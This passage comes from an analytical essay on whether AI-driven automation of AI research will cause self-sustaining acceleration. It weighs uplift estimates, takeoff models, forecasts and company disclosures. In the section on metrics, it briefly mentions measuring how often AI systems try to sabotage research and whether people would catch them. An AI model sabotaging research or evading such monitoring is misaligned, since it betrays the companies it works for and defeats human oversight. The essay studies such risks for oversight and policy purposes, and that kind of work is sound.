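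Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because some of the additional code is longer than necessary or barely useful. He notes that others at METR disagree with him. To convert researchers' output into the pace of research, he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

pace of research = (research uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The table compares these results with the other figures for Anthropic.

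| Measure | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8-fold | Anthropic's own records |
| Output per researcher | about 4-fold | estimates by Anthropic's staff |
| Research uplift from coding agents | about 2.5-fold | Kwa's calculation |
| Pace of research due to AI | below 2-fold | Anthropic's own assessment |
| Pace of capability progress due to AI | about 1.7-fold | METR's study of Anthropic's data |

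The last figure depends partly on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. It is close to Kwa's result, but the match shouldn't be given too much weight. Kwa also had to guess the share of time spent coding, and the two estimates use different baselines. Kwa compares today's research with research without any AI, while METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI was already helping a little.

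The staff poll fits less well. Greenblatt's formula implies that a fourfold uplift would make research 2.1 times as fast, which contradicts Anthropic's own assessment. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Anthropic suspects, or computing power limits research more than the formula assumes.

In April 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. This assessment is hard to check because, according to Kwa, the company did not publish its method. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, notes that it is hard to get accurate answers from staff surveys. It also criticises the report's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

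### Easy improvements first

Even an accurate measurement of today's gains could be a poor guide to later ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of improvements still to be found is:

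share left = λ × e^(−h·H − a·A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h·H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds improvements. The first term covers the improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can find.

In the following invented example, agents can find half of the improvements, and they find those five times as fast as people do for the same money (h is 0.1 and a is 0.5). The table gives the share of improvements found.

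| Total spending | People only | Agents only | Agents first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| 5 | 39% | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 50% | 70% |
| 20 | 86% | 50% | 89% |

The best plan is to switch from agents to people after spending 2.8 units, when another dollar buys as much progress from either. People alone would have needed 4.7 units to make the same progress, so research up to the switch seems to go 1.7 times as fast. But the saving stays at 1.9 units after that, so by the time the company has spent 20 units, the overall speed-up is only 10%.

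Some evidence fits this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a small language model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by 11%. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements credited to AI saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21%. METR's agents also stalled on the speedrun.

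Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up is the kind of result the takeoff model predicts when the starting code is unoptimised. Each new Claude model starts from the same code, so it can make all the easy improvements that earlier models had already found. Starting from the earlier models' best version would show how much further the new model can go.

In one passage, Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's improvements in March 2026 at about a week of professional work, and in another at about a month, so their estimate is very loose. More importantly, they say these gains don't accumulate, because running the agent again finds little new, whereas a person would still make progress in a second week of work.

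A better model can find improvements that were too hard for earlier models, and those improvements can help build the next one. The process sustains itself only if each gain in the ability to find improvements leads to a larger gain in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many improvements are just slightly too hard for the current agents to find, and nobody knows that in advance.

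The model may be too pessimistic because it leaves out that AI also speeds up people's own work and that a human discovery can create new easy improvements for agents to find. Cunningham and Shetty call their version with self-improving agents only a proof of concept. Still, it gives gradualists a good explanation of how AI could make real contributions to AI research without causing a lasting acceleration.

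### How far these results separate the views

Both the gradualist view and the acceleration model predict that AI will write more code and complete longer tasks. If a believer in acceleration had given a 95% chance that Claude would write most of Anthropic's code by 2026, and a gradualist had given 80%, that outcome would favour acceleration by a Bayes factor of only about 1.2.

The difference between researchers' output and the pace of research is more relevant, because gradualists expect the need for human judgement and a shortage of chips to keep much of the gain in output from speeding up research. At present, this also fits both views. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research 1.7 times as fast. If labour and computing power were much harder to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, research would be 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate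 of the acceleration at Anthropic is too uncertain to distinguish the two. If uplift reached 20, the figures would be 5.2 and 2.1, and the difference would be easy to detect.

The evidence also does not show whether the gains compound. If companies release a new model every few months and researchers quickly make the easy improvements each one allows, a series of temporary gains can look like steady acceleration. The acceleration model would have substantial support if each new model raised the pace of progress by more than the last, after allowing for growth in staff and computing power. The companies have not published the figures needed to check this. Anthropic has said only that the pace of its research has not doubled, and OpenAI gives no estimate of the overall pace.

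## Which observations would separate the models, and when could they be made?

Most of what outsiders can observe about AI progress fits both the acceleration model and the gradualist view. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know how much of the research is done by AI, and how fast AI improves after subtracting the effect of more staff and chips. AI companies hold nearly all that information.

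### Eight observations

In the table, "weakly" means that a realistic measurement would barely change the odds between the two views, and "strongly" means that it could change them by a factor of several. The grades are based on judgement rather than calculation.

| Observation | Acceleration model | Gradualist view | Main confounder | Who has the data | Diagnostic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth benchmark gains | Smooth until AI does much of the research | Smooth throughout | Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check | Public | Weakly |
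| AI revenue | Very high before takeoff | High if AI is useful | Prices and market share | Companies, partly public | Weakly |
| Share of code that AI writes | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | Extra code of little value | Companies | Weakly |
| Efficiency growth with inputs held fixed | Keeps rising as AI does more research | Level, or a temporary rise | Better data, lucky discoveries | Companies | Strongly |
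| Uplift per capability point | Rises past about 15% | Levels off below that | Staff misjudge their own productivity | Companies | Strongly |
| Progress during a compute shortage | Continues, because AI labour makes up for missing chips | Slows to the pace of chip supply | Gains from older ideas | Companies; chip prices are public | Strongly, once AI labour is plentiful |
| Time between model generations | Shrinks without smaller gains | Gains per year stay about the same | Release policy | Companies; release dates are public | Weakly on its own |
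| High automation without faster progress | Ends within about two years | Lasts | Overstated automation | Companies | Strongly |

Benchmarks are least reliable on the long tasks that matter most here. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that people struggle to judge even human performance on work that takes weeks or months. Revenue and the share of code written by AI can also mislead. Todd noticed in early 2026 that the industry's revenue growth seemed to be accelerating, but this was due to Anthropic, whose growth might slow after it caught up with OpenAI. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

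Uplift per capability point would be much more informative if it were measured well. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model in October 2026 thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic's capability index was rising by about 28 points a year then, and "a few months" means four, reported productivity doubled over roughly 9 points, or about 8% a point. This is no higher than the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for the preceding period, and well below the 15% at which they think acceleration would sustain itself. However, according to Infobae, METR regarded the figures as very weak evidence because staff answered informal Slack polls with little effort.

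A compute shortage would show whether AI labour can replace experiments. Outsiders could get some evidence from chip prices, which Todd expects to rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips. But customer demand for AI also raises chip prices, so a company would still have to report how fast its algorithms improved during the shortage.

The time between generations is also hard to interpret from outside. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. A large training run can take three months or more, which is longer than those gaps, so some of the work probably ran in parallel. A rapid series of models would be evidence of acceleration only if each one helped to build the next and the gains did not shrink.

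### High automation without faster progress

The clearest evidence against the acceleration model would be AI doing nearly all AI research while progress continues at its old pace. That would be very hard to reconcile with returns to research, r, well above 1. Gradualists can accept it, because they think shortages of chips, judgement or easy ideas could offset the extra labour.

#### How much automation?

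For this test, it is better to measure how much human labour a company would need to get the same research results without AI. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure. In Davidson's simplified formula, acceleration sustains itself once r multiplied by AI's share of the research exceeds 1. AI's share must therefore exceed about 53% if r is 1.89, 80% if r is 1.25 and 95% if r is 1.05.

Below those shares, the model still predicts faster progress, but the pace levels off. If r is 1.25 and AI does half the research, software should improve about 2.7 times as fast as it would without the feedback loop. If AI did half of a company's research for a year or two with almost no speed-up, that would count against the model, although a shortage of chips could explain it. If AI did 95% of the research and there was still almost no speed-up, only values of r barely above 1 would be consistent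 with that result.

#### How long a wait?

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, which helps to set the waiting time. The calculation assumes that software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months, about its current pace, and uses the average of three central estimates from past research.

The following table shows when progress would be twice as fast, using the same method and assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress.

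| r | Months from full automation until progress is twice as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.89 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 11 |
| 1.25 | 17 |
| 1.1 | 37 |
| 1 or less | never |

An immediate jump in research when AI takes over would shorten these times, and a shortage of chips would lengthen them. New ideas also take a few months to reach a finished model. Two years at 95% automation or more therefore seems a fair standard. If progress were still less than twice as fast by then, an r of 1.25 or higher would be hard to defend.

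Even two flat years would not settle the question. Suppose someone who expects acceleration had put a 20% chance on r being close enough to 1 to make them unsurprising, and a gradualist had been nearly certain of them. The result would favour gradualism by a Bayes factor of about 5, so someone who began with even odds would still give acceleration about a 17% chance.

#### How much faster should progress be?

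People also disagree about how much a given uplift in researchers' productivity should speed up progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40-fold given the staff's estimate of fourfold. The post estimates that making researchers work about 5 times as fast would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times as fast.

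If the pace of progress equals uplift raised to a fixed power, each of these claims also implies a pace for other levels of uplift:

| Whose conversion | Uplift that doubles the pace | Pace at an uplift of 12 | Pace at an uplift of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

METR's figures imply that AI sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. This would fit a true uplift of about 3.4 under Redwood Research's conversion between uplift and speed of progress, or about 17 under Anthropic's. Nobody can tell whether progress is slower than the acceleration model predicts until someone measures uplift more reliably than a staff poll does and the model's supporters choose a conversion in advance.

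#### How a defender could reply

A defender could say that the remaining human work was holding everything back. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already describes human code review as a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much the whole can speed up. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research could be at most 20 times as fast. The speedup could be much smaller if people also had to check everything the AI produced. This is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few months, but a human bottleneck lasting years is what many gradualists predict.

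Another possible reply is that a lack of chips is limiting automated researchers. This would abandon the idea of an explosion driven by software alone, but it would still allow a slower loop in which AI helps to design chips and earns the money to buy them. A defender could also argue that companies were making fast progress but hiding it, or that the benchmarks had become too easy to show it. An auditor with access to internal models could check both claims.

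Deliberate restraint is the most convincing excuse, because the acceleration model assumes that companies use AI to go faster. Regulation or a pause would suspend the test while it lasted. Moving researchers to other work also interferes with the test, but less. In a report with data up to October 2026, OpenAI says that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. Defenders of the model should say beforehand which of these obstacles they expect and how an outsider could recognise it, because otherwise they could explain away any result.

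### The data that companies would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues name the three most important gaps in what outsiders know: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI labour, and how much of the research AI contributes. They also ask for the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and trials that measure what a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity.

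The division of spending matters because it determines how quickly total research input has grown. If a company minimises its costs, total input grows at the average of the individual inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. If growth is steady, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by this average gives r.

In the following invented example, two companies have identical growth in every input and in efficiency. They differ only in how they divide their spending.

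| | Growth per year (natural logs) | Share of spending, company A | Share of spending, company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 0.8 | 40% | 35% |
| Experiments | 1.2 | 55% | 45% |
| AI labour | 3.0 | 5% | 20% |
| **Total research input** | | **grows by 1.13** | **grows by 1.42** |
| **r if efficiency grows by 1.3** | | **1.15** | **0.92** |

A single undisclosed number can therefore determine whether the estimate of r is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on AI labour for research. Their formula is also least reliable when AI labour is growing quickly, because growth is then unsteady. Companies would therefore need to publish figures for several years.

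*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics: five from experiments, two from surveys, three from records of daily work and four from company accounts and policies. About half of the metrics mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and whether people would catch them.

The most useful metric for takeoff is the yearly reduction in the computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. Other metrics include how many researchers a company employs, how those researchers spend their time, how the company divides its chips among activities, and what share of research spending goes to computing. The paper suggests that companies could report some sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Outside groups could estimate headcount and chip use from public sources.

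Some of these metrics could mislead if used alone. Computing's share of spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive or training runs grew. Similarly, a company might hire more people because AI had made each of them more valuable. The paper recommends using the metrics together.

Companies have disclosed part of what these two papers ask for:

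| Requested data | What companies had disclosed by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Anthropic showed METR internal data but redacted most of the key evidence |
| Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | OpenAI gave the growth of coding models' share of research computing, but not its level |
| AI's contribution to research | Anthropic gave the share of work that Claude leads, and OpenAI gave success rates on real tasks |
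| Researchers' productivity | Both gave measures of output per person |
| Researchers' time | OpenAI gave the growth of work on safety and alignment |

OpenAI's October data are the most detailed so far. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

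OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, which is far below the estimates from Anthropic's polls.

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. These figures are close to a measure of what OpenAI spends on AI labour, but list prices aren't OpenAI's costs, and the median is a poor guide to the total when some researchers use about ten times as much.

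Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a note for METR that companies had released a lot of useful data in the preceding six months but could release much more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what values of these metrics it would limit automation.

### Forecasts that name a date

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made unusually specific predictions. In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress at the leading company to 1.5 times the rate without AI in early 2026, about twice that rate by the end of 2026 and three times in January 2027. AI fully automates coding in March 2027. By September 2027, the company makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week.

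In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace held, the 23 months from publication to fully automated coding would become about 35, moving that milestone from March 2027 to about March 2028.

Later evidence is mixed. thezvi thinks the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. That is plausible if algorithms supply about half of all progress and AI speeds up only that half. A 1.7-fold increase in the total pace then requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast, slightly more than in the scenario's late 2026.

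Naam reaches the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the length of real research tasks on which OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. He also thinks the gap is widening.

Both assessments can be right, because agents that often fail at long tasks can still speed up the people who supervise them. But *AI 2027* assumes agents will work with little supervision by 2027, so slow growth in reliable task length is evidence against its later dates.

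The AI Futures Project's newer model uses milestones that are easier to check than a story. One of them, the Automated Coder, is roughly an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The median answer to a similar question about whole research teams in OpenAI's survey was 40%, which suggests this milestone was still some way off in October.

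#### What a missed date would show

A dated forecast combines a model with estimates of many inputs, such as the growth of computing power and the difficulty of the last tasks to automate. If the predicted event doesn't happen by that date, any of those estimates could be wrong. Changing one parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can shift its date for automated coding by two decades, so if coding isn't automated by the earlier date, that would hardly test the feedback loop.

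Suppose someone gives the acceleration model a 60% chance of being right. If it is right, they think there is a 20% chance that the acceleration will be obvious by the end of 2027, a 40% chance that it will become obvious between 2028 and 2032, and a 40% chance that it will take longer. If no acceleration is obvious by the end of 2027, a forecast that it would be obvious by then has failed, but their confidence in the model falls only from 60% to 55%. If there is still none by the end of 2032, their confidence falls to 38%.

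A series of missed dates therefore counts against the model. It counts for less if forecasters spread their predictions over many decades, because they then assign little probability to any one year. In a 2025 METR pilot study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If this didn't happen, it would be only weak evidence against either forecast.

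Forecasts can also be too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits its author's 14 January predictions for the year. A month after making them, the author already considered the software engineering predictions much too conservative. This was evidence of fast progress in coding, but it had little bearing on whether AI research would accelerate itself.

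Conditional forecasts would test the model more directly. A supporter could predict, for example, that progress will be at least twice as fast within two years of AI doing 95% of the research. Such a prediction doesn't depend on when automation arrives, so supporters could not blame its failure on a delay in building better AI.

### Evidence may arrive late and inside companies first

Strong evidence for acceleration will probably appear only once acceleration is under way. Outsiders would learn of it even later, because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

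METR's study of Anthropic shows how long this delay can be. METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report a week later. The case for a continuing acceleration depended on models that Anthropic had not released. According to thezvi, even METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

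If progress were ten times as fast, even an 11-week study, which is quick by the standards of research or government, would span about two years of progress at the old pace, and its findings would be out of date on publication. In an update published on 20 November 2026, METR concluded that models' abilities in AI research were rising quickly and were also becoming harder to measure.

METR reported seeing no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data to further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the study. A firm finding of this kind would be important evidence against gradualism.

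#### The case for preparing in advance

The September 2026 paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes a software-driven explosion as possible but uncertain. Its more than 20 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They judged that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion but were probably approaching it.

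Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would move too fast for normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. They recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report standard indicators of research automation and placing independent evaluators inside some companies. They say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. OpenAI also supports mandatory public reporting.

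The plan's weakness is that nobody has defined its trigger. The paper suggests tracking AI's share of research contributions and the pace of algorithmic progress, but it gives no values at which governments should act, and it says an intelligence explosion is difficult to define precisely. Even a defined threshold helps only if people can agree on whether a company has reached it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, from reading the policy and METR's report, that Anthropic had already crossed it.

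Evidence against acceleration would take longer to arrive than evidence for it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that system did nearly all of the company's research, a sharp acceleration could become visible within months. But the two-year test of whether high automation can occur without faster progress could not end before 2030. Governments that wait for a decisive answer would probably get it in time to act on it only if the gradualists are right.

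#### Could the 2026 training pauses serve as experiments?

A pause could in principle show how much AI contributes to research, if a company stopped using AI agents but kept its staff and experiments unchanged. The pauses of 2026 were very different. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. At the pace of recent years, the best models gain only about 0.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in two weeks, less than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Researchers could also use the time and the idle chips for other work.

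OpenAI's September pause looks more useful. According to the Press Trust of India, it covered training, evaluation and the use of tools by the company's most capable models, so it may have taken the best agents away from some researchers. If AI makes research 1.7 times as fast, losing it completely for two weeks would set research back about six days. That is too little to affect the next model's scores, but it could noticeably reduce the number of experiments each team completes.

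OpenAI could compare teams that lost their usual agents with teams that had relied on older models. The comparison would still be flawed because the pause followed safety incidents and researchers were already moving to safety work. Many probably switched to weaker agents instead of working without AI, and the median researcher's use of AI was 62% higher in October than in September. The pauses are therefore poor evidence about long-term acceleration, though OpenAI's internal records might give a better estimate of current uplift than a survey.
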